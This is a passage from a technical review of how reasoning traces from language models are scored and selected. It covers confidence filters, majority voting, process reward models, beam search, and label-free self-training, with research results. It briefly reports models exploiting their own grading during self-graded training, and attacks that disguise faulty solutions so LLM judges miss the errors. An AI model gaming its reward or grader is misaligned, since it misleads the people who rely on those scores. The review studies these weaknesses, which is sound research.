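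The smaller sample can't be the whole explanation, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used 128 traces in *Believe Your Model* and did better. Their filter fits two bell curves to the confidence scores for each question and keeps the traces in the higher-confidence curve. It then uses a vote among the rejected traces to pick a probable wrong answer, and removes that answer from the kept traces unless it leads there too. The average over five benchmarks rose from 73.1% to 77.0% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 73.9% to 76.0% for Qwen3-32B. A cutoff that adapts to each question can remove fewer traces when few look weak. Model size may matter too. On ReClor, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that confidence separated right traces from wrong ones only slightly better than chance in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and much better in a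 7-billion-parameter one.

DeepConf's score partly reflects length. A long trace has more windows than a short one, so its lowest window confidence tends to be lower. Mallappa (2026) tested this in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, again using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 16 traces for each of 500 problems. Mallappa measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a random correct trace scores higher than a random wrong trace for the same problem, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

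| Way of ranking traces | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Correct traces are usually shorter, so preferring short traces helps on average, but it penalizes any correct solution that needs more steps. Length doesn't explain every gain from using confidence, however. Wang, Liu and colleagues split their traces into a shorter and a longer half, and their rule kept its advantage in both. Confidence also falls sharply when the model writes a word like "Wait" and rechecks its work, and Mallappa found a dip of the same shape in correct and incorrect traces.

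Confidence is also less useful when the errors are factual. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *DeepLook*, which writes a single trace and branches only where confidence drops. It keeps the branches whose continuations look most confident, then takes a vote. On mathematics contests, it matched or beat DeepConf's strict setting in 12 of 16 comparisons with 87% fewer tokens. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, its accuracy advantage disappeared because the model continued as confidently from coherent but false statements as from true ones, so its confidence could not expose these errors.

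### Asking the model whether it is right

Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. They usually show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability it gives to "true". Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tried this with Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The AUROC was 0.47, so the model tended slightly to give wrong answers higher probabilities than right ones. Combining this probability with other signals gave worse results than using those signals alone.

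Sakai and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had damaged the model's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often it is right. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which produces unusually erratic text. Results from a very small model under these conditions are weak evidence about stronger ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings did identify the only correct solution to the AIME problem. The small model's result still shows that stated confidence needs testing on each model before anyone uses it to discard answers.

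Agreement within small groups of samples worked better. Sakai and colleagues divided 128 samples into 16 groups of eight, and each group voted for its most common answer. If a group's samples disagreed, part of its vote went to groups with similar reasoning. A minority answer could win if samples agreed within the groups that voted for it and disagreed within the groups that voted for the majority answer. On the 8,099 questions where no answer got votes from 12 or more groups, this method was right and the plain vote wrong 366 times, and the reverse happened 185 times. But every tie in the plain vote counted as wrong, so some of the 366 may be cases where the method broke a tie rather than overturned a majority.

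### How often a correct answer loses the vote

The count depends on the questions and the model. The table divides questions into those where the vote was right, those where the correct answer was in the sample but lost the vote, and those where it was missing. The first three rows use 16 samples per question. The last row uses 24 but covers only the three most common answers, so its final column also includes questions whose correct answer ranked fourth or lower.

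| Questions and source | Vote right | Correct answer lost the vote | Correct answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, three models (Ma and Zhang) | 78.4% | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| MATH500, 1.5-billion-parameter model (Mallappa) | 92.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| GSM8K, 1.5-billion-parameter model (Mallappa) | 91.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B (Cai and colleagues) | 94.5% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

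In Mallappa's MATH500 sample, the vote discarded a correct answer on one of 200 questions. On GSM8K, the same model's vote discarded a correct answer on 21 of 300 questions, which accounted for most of its errors. A better selection rule could improve accuracy considerably on GSM8K but hardly at all on MATH500. Some of the discarded answers may have been lucky guesses.

### Rescues and regressions

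The sample often contains a correct answer, but this doesn't show which minority answer is correct. Overriding the vote can change a wrong answer to a right one (a rescue) or a right answer to a wrong one (a regression). Ma and Zhang measured both. After a vote over 16 responses, they collected eight more answers and overrode the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer.

The further answers came from more reasoning by the same model, running programs the model wrote, or a second model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each level of agreement. The figures for second models are averages over three pairs of models.

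| Source of the eight answers | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate second model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate second model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model almost never changed the result. Even when five matching answers among the eight new responses were enough to override the vote, this happened in only 1.0% of cases, although a correct answer had lost the vote in 9.3%. When the vote was wrong, the new responses failed to agree on an answer 60% of the time and repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time. The formula for P(a) predicts this, because new samples from the same model come from the same distribution as the old ones.

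Requiring five executed programs to agree produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six produced 2.6 rescues and no regressions. Running a program removes arithmetic slips and can search thousands of cases that the model couldn't write out. But it isn't a full verifier, because it doesn't show that the program solves the right problem. In a smaller test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang also asked the model to predict what its programs would print. The predictions led to no overrides. Running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but the changes affected only five distinct questions.

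At the loosest setting, more accurate second models made 9.0 rescues and about 0.4 regressions per 100 cases. However, anyone with access to the better model could have used it alone. With Qwen3-30B as the second model, the weakest model's score rose from 69.6% to 83.6%, but Qwen3-30B's own vote scored 84.2%.

Requiring stricter agreement reduced regressions mostly by reducing overrides. When eight out of eight had to agree, the programs changed the vote on only eight distinct questions, and the more accurate models changed it on five. These are too few to show that unanimous overrides are safe.

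Cai and colleagues got slightly better results from the model itself by changing what they asked it. Their method, ARBITER, has the model state how it interprets a question before solving it again, and also solve it with each leading answer's interpretation as a hint. ARBITER combines this evidence with the original vote and switches to the runner-up only if that answer comes out ahead overall. In one case, 18 samples had given the wrong answer and 4 the right one. The right answer then led 13 to 8 among the solutions that began with an interpretation and 4 to 0 among those with a hint, so ARBITER switched to it.

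Across three models and three benchmarks, ARBITER overrode the vote 168 times. It corrected a wrong answer 78 times, replaced a right answer with a wrong one 35 times, and replaced one wrong answer with another 55 times. The net gain was 43 out of 6,267 cases, or 0.7 percentage points. Most of the other methods that Cai and colleagues tried, including having the model review its own answers, did worse than leaving the vote alone. When the vote is already right 95% of the time, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a rule for overriding it has to be very selective to help.

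Agents that act on websites show the same pattern. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) replaced voting over the next action with an arbiter, an extra model call that chooses among the proposed actions. The arbiter improved average performance, mainly on steps where several actions had support. On steps where the proposals already agreed, it sometimes overrode a correct choice.

### Shared steps and uncommon routes

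Another way to look for a correct minority is to check whether its traces agree on their reasoning as well as their answer. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this by breaking traces into steps and merging the steps that make the same point. A step's weight is the share of traces that contain it, multiplied by the average weight of the steps it rests on. If different traces support a step in different ways, the method uses the best-supported way. It also treats each final answer as a step, and returns the answer with the greatest weight.

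This rule rarely overturns a clear majority, because an answer's share of the traces is part of its weight. Suppose 8 of 12 traces reach one answer and 4 reach another, and each trace's decisive step follows from facts that all 12 state. If all four minority traces share their decisive step, the minority answer weighs 4/12 × 4/12. If m of the majority traces share theirs, the majority answer weighs 8/12 × m/12. The minority wins only if m is 1, meaning no two majority traces share a decisive step. With a 7–5 split, the minority can win when m is as high as 3. In a tie, the answer whose traces agree more on their reasoning wins.

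The results fit this arithmetic. In 4,857 comparisons over seven benchmarks, Reasoning Consensus was right and the vote wrong 110 times, and the reverse happened 91 times. The changes were concentrated in close votes. On ties, the method was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers.

Rewarding shared steps can also penalize correct reasoning. On puzzles about short stories, traces that reached the right answer often did so in different ways, so they shared few steps and gained little weight. On problems from a logic set where the correct answer was "uncertain", the method corrected one wrong answer but replaced nine correct answers with wrong ones. Many different arguments can show that a conclusion is uncertain, and the method gave them less weight because they varied.

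Discarding a minority answer is therefore different from discarding an uncommon route to the majority answer. In one tax-law question, eight of twelve traces mixed up which person was the taxpayer, and they outvoted the four that read the statute correctly. In a physics question, four traces calculated a probability from an inner product and four from a ratio of lengths. Both groups reached the same answer, so a vote on answers counts all eight traces equally, and it would still do so if only one had used the ratio of lengths.

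Confidence filters and shared-step weights score the reasoning, so they can penalise an uncommon route even when its answer wins. A plain vote counts only final answers, so such a route can be lost only after the vote, if the system keeps a single trace that reached the winning answer to show to a user or to train on.

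## Learned scorers of reasoning steps

Voting can't compare proofs or plans, which have no short answer to count, and it can't choose among traces that reach the same answer. Developers handle both cases by training a separate language model to score solutions. Unlike a verifier, this learned scorer only estimates whether reasoning is correct, and its estimates depend on the examples it was trained on.

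### Scoring whole solutions and single steps

An outcome reward model scores complete solutions. Its developers sample many solutions to problems with known answers, label each one by whether its final answer is right, and train the model to predict the label. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes that this labelling counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

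A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies these scores to get the probability that every step is correct. If ten steps score 0.95 each, the product is 0.60, and lowering one score to 0.3 reduces it to 0.19. A single low score can therefore cause a sound solution to be rejected. Other systems use the average or the lowest step score.

In best-of-N sampling, the program generates N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a version of beam search that scores partial solutions. The program keeps w partial solutions, has the model propose N/w next steps for each, scores all N extended solutions and keeps the best w. Best-of-N can still return a correct solution with one low-scoring step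 if the other solutions score lower, but beam search may discard it before it is complete, as it can when it ranks by likelihood.

### What a step label measures

Human labels for single steps are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation instead. They stop a solution after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and count how many continuations reach the known answer. A soft label is the share of continuations that do, and a hard label marks the step as correct if at least one does.

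Both labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, which depends on the model that finishes the solution. Suppose a step is sound but leaves a calculation that the finishing model gets right only 5% of the time. The soft label will average 0.05. With eight continuations, all eight fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸), so even the lenient hard label usually marks the step as wrong. If a stronger model got the calculation right half the time, all eight would fail only 0.4% of the time, and the hard label would almost always mark the same step as correct.

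*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem by comparing labels from four finishing models with those in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. When a Monte Carlo label placed the first error too early, the finishing model usually had a low success rate on that problem. Labels also placed errors too late, because a model can repair a mistake and still reach the right answer. For a strong Qwen model, this happened mostly on problems it usually solved. To correct for the finishing model's ability, *SCAN* divides the success rate after a step by the model's success rate on the whole problem, and caps the result at 1. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time from the start and 5% of the time after a given step, the step's label rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

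Accepting every step that ever leads to success can also mislabel steps. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that when very few continuations succeed, they often succeed for incidental reasons, such as correcting the step later. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used a language model to find continuations that corrected the step, and counted these as failures. This improved the labels' agreement with human labels for all seven models they used to write continuations. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, agreement rose from 61.0% to 68.2%.

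Sound steps are harder to label correctly when the finishing model can't complete the solution from them, because a failed continuation doesn't show which step was at fault. Xie and colleagues train a scorer on the imperfect labels, then replace any label that differs strongly from the scorer's prediction. This can correct the label of a wrongly rejected unusual step only if the scorer already rates the step highly.

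Some scorers learn without labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) place a plus or minus sign after each step and use the probabilities a language model gives these signs as the training signal. Their scorer was competitive with scorers trained on human step labels when selecting among eight solutions. Searching with such a scorer is close to self-guided search, because all the scorer's information about correctness comes from a model's own probabilities.

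### A tree of easy and hard steps

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove that, under certain assumptions, scoring reasoning steps by their chance of success loses rare correct solutions. They model a solution as a path through L layers of states, from a question in the first layer to an answer in the last. Each state represents a statement in the reasoning, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

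From each state, the model can take up to M easy steps, each with a probability of about 1/M. Every other step is either impossible or hard, with a probability far below 1/M². A path is easy if all its steps are easy, and hard if at least one step is hard.

The model also distinguishes valid paths, which solve some of the questions in a task, from correct paths, which solve the particular question asked. For example, comparing 3.9 with 3.11 digit by digit gives the right answer, and so does calculating the difference. Only calculation works for comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0. Both paths are valid for the task of comparing numbers, but digit comparison is the easy path and calculation is the hard one.

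Bu and colleagues then assume that a valid path's chance of being correct for a random question is proportional to its likelihood among the valid paths. A path's outcome score is the share of the task's questions that it solves, and a step's score is the average success rate of everything the model might write after it. When an easy path and a hard path branch from the same state, the step along the easy path therefore scores higher.

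Their theorem on scorers concerns questions that only hard paths can solve, where each hard path branches off from a valid easy one. With enough candidates, step scoring almost always takes the easy branch where the paths split, and so fails. If M is 10, the chance that a particular easy step is missing falls from about 35% with ten candidates to less than 1% with 44. Outcome scoring also almost always fails with enough samples, but the whole easy path has to appear among them. With M = 10 and four layers, a sample follows that path only about one time in a thousand, so it takes thousands of samples to make failure nearly certain.

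The companion theorem is that enough RLVR training pushes the probability of every valid hard path arbitrarily close to zero. Easy steps lead to rewards more often, so training strengthens them at the expense of hard steps. The proof assumes exact averages instead of random samples and no penalty for drifting from the base model. A suitable penalty, like the one in the *Tulu 3* objective, can preserve the hard paths. The proof's bound on the number of training updates grows as M^L, so for long solutions, reaching the limit may take far more updates than any practical training run.

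In a simulation with four layers of two states each, Bu and colleagues measured how often each method produced each kind of path on the target task. The two scoring methods chose among 15 candidates. REINFORCE and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Valid easy paths | Valid hard paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| Step scoring | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
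| Outcome scoring | 21.0% | 7.3% | 71.7% |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |

Step scoring removed most of the hard paths, but also all the invalid ones. Since the easy path solves 73% of the questions, the single-attempt success rate rose from roughly 17% to 72%. The share of questions solved at least once in 30 attempts fell from 71% to 65%. This drop is about 12 of 200 questions and could be due to chance.

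Outcome scoring hardly changed anything, which the theorem doesn't explain. The easy path made up a fifth of the base model's output, so a set of 15 candidates would have included it about 97% of the time, and the scorer should then have chosen it. The simulation therefore supports the theorem for step scoring only.

This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that correctness is proportional to likelihood, which makes the easy path the best choice when the question is unknown. The second is that the scorer's scores are averages over all the questions in a task, so they don't reflect which question was asked. A real scorer receives the question as input and might detect that 0.8 + 3.1 requires addition. If it did, the easy path's better average would no longer matter. Bu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, and their theory leaves out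 noisy rewards and differences in solution length.

### Do scorers mark down unusual solutions?

Some scorers seem to depend little on the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested open scorers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Deleting the question changed the scores less than changing its numbers or substituting a different question. When a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 66.5% if the scorer saw the question and 66.1% if it didn't. The model without a scorer averaged 64.4%.

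However, a solution often repeats the important facts from the question, so a scorer can assess it without seeing the question. The scores also changed when the question contradicted the solution, so the scorer did use the question when it was provided. Bu and colleagues cite these findings as evidence that scorers give higher scores to common patterns, but Xu and colleagues measured consistency rather than frequency, and a rare proof can be consistent.

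If scorers undervalue difficult steps, they should reject more correct solutions on harder problems. Xie and colleagues report this pattern on ProcessBench. The table lists the benchmarks in order of difficulty and shows how often each scorer accepted error-free solutions. The first two scorers were trained on Monte Carlo labels and the third on filtered ones. The last is a general model instructed to look for errors.

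| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-MC | 92.7% | 77.8% | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 91.7% | 82.0% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 96.4% | 90.4% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.9% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 90.9% |

The first scorer rejected nearly half of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH. Filtering the labels helped a lot, so much of the problem probably comes from how developers produce labels. But difficult problems don't necessarily require unusual reasoning, and longer solutions also give a scorer more chances to reject a correct step. A scorer that wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps will reject 26% of correct ten-step solutions.

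In the closest thing to a direct test, process reward models showed little bias against correct alternative solutions. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) included 165 such solutions in *PRMBench*, a benchmark for these models. The 14 open models they tested averaged 95.3 out of 100 on these solutions, and the lowest scored 86.1. Humans scored 96.2.

A scorer that accepts every step would do well on this test, though, because the solutions contain no wrong steps. MetaMath-13B, a mathematical language model acting as a judge, scored 99.5 on the alternative solutions but only 49.4 on the whole benchmark. The alternative solutions also came from a reasoning model, QwQ, and Song and colleagues did not measure how rare these solutions were.

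*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a related bias, that judges given a reference solution penalize valid solutions that take a different approach. The researchers did not test this, but they did test whether resemblance to the reference can hide errors. They altered faulty mathematics solutions to look more like the reference and checked whether judges that had found the error now missed it. These attacks and similar ones on creative writing succeeded against one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, more than 45% of the time.

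None of these studies sorts correct solutions by how rarely a model writes them and then compares their scores. The AIME solution ending in 601 is a single example of a rare correct solution that a judge rated highly.

### Wrong steps that score well

There is much stronger direct evidence that scorers accept wrong steps than that they reject unusual correct ones. Several studies count the correct steps or solutions that scorers reject, but they don't show whether those were unusual. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares two errors, rejecting correct steps and accepting wrong ones. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two and shows how well the model separates right steps from wrong ones.

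| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 26.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 16.7 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 34.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 41.1 |

Qwen-PRM-7B accepts over two thirds of wrong steps, while GenPRM-7B rejects nearly half of correct ones. The two models separate correct steps from wrong ones about equally well but differ in how strict they are. So a scorer's errors depend partly on how its developers built it, and not all scorers tend to reject correct steps.

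Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency partly to training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A typical wrong solution contains many correct steps, so scorers are trained on far more correct steps than wrong ones. Training scorers on pairs of right and wrong next steps for the same partial solution reduced the share of wrong steps they accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

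Correct final answers can hide this weakness. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested scorers on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Every open process reward model tested, except the two released with the paper, detected the faulty reasoning in fewer than half of these solutions.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the two errors affect best-of-N differently. Suppose a share p of the solutions is correct, and the scorer accepts all of these along with a share α of the wrong ones. As N grows, the chance of returning a correct solution approaches

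p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the limit is 71%, however many solutions the model writes. If the scorer accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some correct ones, the limit is 100%, because it eventually accepts a correct one.

The formula also shows that a scorer can lose rare correct solutions by accepting wrong ones. At a success rate of one in 200, as on the AIME problem, a scorer with α = 0.1 would return a correct solution only about 5% of the time, because it would accept about 20 wrong solutions along with each correct one.

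Wrongly rejecting correct solutions is harmless in the long run only if the scorer never accepts wrong solutions and its rejections are somewhat random. If it does accept wrong solutions, rejecting correct ones lowers the limit. In the example with p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, rejecting half of the correct solutions reduces it from 71% to 56%. If a scorer always rejects the only approach that works on a problem, more samples won't help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to avoid a systematic error but not a random one. A model trained against a scorer that consistently rejects a valid approach could therefore learn to stop using it.

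### How search magnifies scoring errors

Even when scoring errors are unbiased, a search is more likely to choose the wrong candidate as it considers more of them. Joo and Klabjan treat a score as the true value of a partial solution plus a fixed bias and random noise. The highest score then tends to go to a candidate with unusually favourable noise. Suppose only one candidate can still reach the right answer, and its true value is 1 while every other candidate's is 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the good candidate gets the highest score 76% of the time against one rival, 34% against nine and 8% against 99.

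Rare correct reasoning is especially vulnerable to this effect because it competes with many other candidates. Beam search increases the risk by repeating the selection at every step. If the only good partial solution has a 90% chance of being kept at each step, it has a 35% chance of being kept through ten. Wider beams help because more scoring errors must occur together to eliminate a good candidate. Joo and Klabjan also assume that scores are noisiest in the early steps, when the final answer is still far away. Beam search may have to choose between approaches at that stage.

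In experiments, scorers often add little. Xie and colleagues had scorers choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on four benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 75.8% accuracy, the best process reward model 76.1%, and a scorer trained on plain Monte Carlo labels 71.5%, below greedy decoding's 72.7%. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 81.8% of the problems, so even the best scorer chose a wrong solution when a correct one was available on nearly 6% of the problems.

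*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that scorer-guided search beat unguided repeated sampling at first but fell behind as the number of samples grew. In one comparison, which used a scorer trained on final outcomes, repeated sampling overtook guided search at four samples and led by about 20% at 32. The gap was larger on harder problems. Either pruning correct steps or pursuing wrong ones could produce this pattern.

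Joo and Klabjan reduced the damage without retraining the scorer. Their search keeps a set of partial solutions that is both high-scoring and varied, rather than just the highest-scoring ones. It improved on ordinary scorer-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods they tested in 14 of 16 settings. Ordinary search was therefore probably discarding useful branches with slightly lower scores, but the experiment doesn't show whether those branches contained unusual reasoning.

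## Self-training without an answer key

When a search discards a correct trace, the model can still write it again next time. Self-training can prevent this because it changes the model. The model writes several traces for each question, a rule selects some of them, and a training algorithm makes the selected traces more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch, so earlier selections affect which traces are available to select later.

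Early versions of this loop used an answer key. In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model wrote out reasoning for each question, trained on the reasoning that reached the known answer, and repeated the process. Without an answer key, the model has to supply the rule for choosing which reasoning to keep.

### Votes, confidence and self-grading

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It uses a majority vote, treating the most common answer as correct and giving a reward of 1 to every trace that ends in it and 0 to the rest.

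Confidence rewards score each trace separately. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several of them, including the one used by a method called Intuitor:

r = (1/n) Σ D(U ‖ P_t), over the n tokens of the trace

P_t is the model's probability distribution for token t, U spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Apart from a constant, this is DeepConf's token score averaged over the trace, with k set to the vocabulary size. Another method, RENT, rewards low entropy, which also means the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens.

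The model can also grade its own traces when asked whether they are correct, and train on the ones it approves.

*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) points out that voting discards the information in minority traces, while confidence rewards can reinforce wrong answers that the model gives confidently. A confidence reward could in principle favour a correct minority answer, but only if the model generates it with more confidence than the popular wrong one.

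### Why more votes can make the label worse

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. If the training label comes from a single trace, it is correct 40% of the time. With nine votes, the correct answer needs at least five, which happens about 27% of the time. With 65 votes, it needs at least 33, which happens about 5% of the time. Adding votes makes the label more likely to match the model's most frequent answer, which is wrong in this example.

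*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chance of a majority vote missing the model's most likely answer shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. The votes don't show whether that answer is correct, since a wrong answer can win by as large a margin as a right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses outside tools to check answers, so that a wrong answer can lose even when it is the most common one.

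Repeated rounds of training make the error much harder to undo. If the vote picks the wrong answer in every round, and each round doubles that answer's odds against the correct one, those odds grow exponentially.

| Rounds of training | Traces with the correct answer | Chance that nine votes choose it | Chance that nine traces include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 27% | 99% |
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 92% |
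| 2 | 14% | 0.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.03% | 51% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.001% | 31% |

Before training, almost any batch of nine traces contains the correct answer, so anyone with a verifier would find it. After ten rounds of training, only about one trace in 1,500 contains it.

If a correct answer that starts with a 40% share happens to win the first round of voting, its share rises to 57% and training then favours it. This happens 27% of the time with nine votes but only 5% of the time with 65. Using fewer votes doesn't solve the problem, though, because a nine-vote round is just as likely to overturn a correct answer that starts at 60%.

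He and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, that probability approaches 1. In the limit, the traces that reach that answer keep their original proportions relative to one another. In theory, then, majority rewards eliminate minority answers but preserve uncommon ways of reaching the majority answer. In practice, each update uses a small batch of traces, so training may not preserve them.

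In the proof, the penalty applies only to drift from the previous round's model. If it applied to drift from the original model instead, training could multiply the winning answer's odds by at most e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. In the example, the correct answer would keep about 20% of the probability at β = 1, but almost none at β = 0.1, where the factor is about 22,000.

### What sharpening can achieve

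Huang and colleagues analyse a simple form of self-training in which the reward is the trace's log-likelihood. For each question, the model writes N traces and trains on the most likely one. Training succeeds if, on nearly all questions, the new model gives nearly all its probability to the original model's most likely trace. Once that trace has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always produces it.

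The cost depends on how often the original model writes that trace. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = the average of 1/p(τ*) over all questions

Here τ* is the likeliest trace for a question. If it has a probability of 1% on every question, C is 100, and about 300 samples will include it 95% of the time. If its probability is one in a million, reaching the same 95% takes about three million samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples traces and reads their likelihoods needs samples in proportion to C. Training on the likeliest of N traces comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can do better, but the proof assumes the model has additional structure.

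Even the most likely version of a long trace has a tiny probability, so C would be extremely large for most reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues also prove weaker results, in which training only has to find traces whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. These weaker results require much less coverage.

None of these conditions involves correctness. As with any sharpening, a good answer becomes easier to produce only if the model already gives it a reasonable probability and ranks it first. If the model ranks a wrong answer first, training that works perfectly will make it give that answer almost every time.

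Huang and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-Mini on the most likely of 50 traces per question. Compared with the original model's greedy decoding, accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. These are relative gains, measured at the best point in training, and finding that point requires an answer key. The models they tested almost always wrote a correct answer at least once in 50 attempts, so a better selection rule could have raised accuracy further.

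### Early gains and later collapse

In the broadest test of how far label-free training scales, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority rewards on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three contests. At first, the model did at least as well as one trained on the true answers. Later, its traces increasingly agreed with one another, while the rewards became less accurate and test scores fell.

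They varied the temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of samples, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Five rewards also failed, in different ways. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and Intuitor's reward. Rewarding a trace's total probability led to very short answers, as it did when Talwar and colleagues trained a base model toward the power distribution. Entropy rewards led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

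Smaller training sets delayed or prevented the collapse. Over 600 steps, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but not on 512 or more. He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the training labels was correct, yet scores on two contests had improved. They suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. It may also improve general habits, such as giving answers in the right format, which help on other problems even if the training answers are wrong.

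A small training set doesn't guarantee stability, however. Wang and colleagues trained five models on the questions from six benchmarks. The table shows some of their results as average accuracy over 32 attempts per question.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Majority reward (TTRL) | Low-entropy reward (RENT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 72.4% | 76.1% | collapsed |
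| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 50.7% | 62.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5% | 10.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 0.8% | collapsed | collapsed |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2025 | 0.3% | collapsed | collapsed |

RENT collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and TTRL in three. Wang and colleagues' method, which makes smaller updates when the vote is close, collapsed only in the last two rows of the table, where the original models were right less than 1% of the time. In a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025, the model's answers came to agree with one another almost completely, but almost all of its training labels remained wrong.

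The starting model matters as well as the data. In He and colleagues' experiments with majority rewards on DAPO-17k, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A similar Qwen model that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also found that a model's initial reasoning ability largely determines whether this kind of training succeeds.

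Self-grading held up better in one favourable case. He and colleagues had two Qwen3 base models solve Countdown puzzles and judge their own solutions. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the models began to exploit their own grading, but then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. The smaller model learned with only one of two grading prompts, while its instruction-trained version learned with both. He and colleagues class this as an external reward because checking an expression is much easier than finding one. But the model still does the checking, so the result may not carry over to problems where errors are hard to spot.

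### Which problems lose

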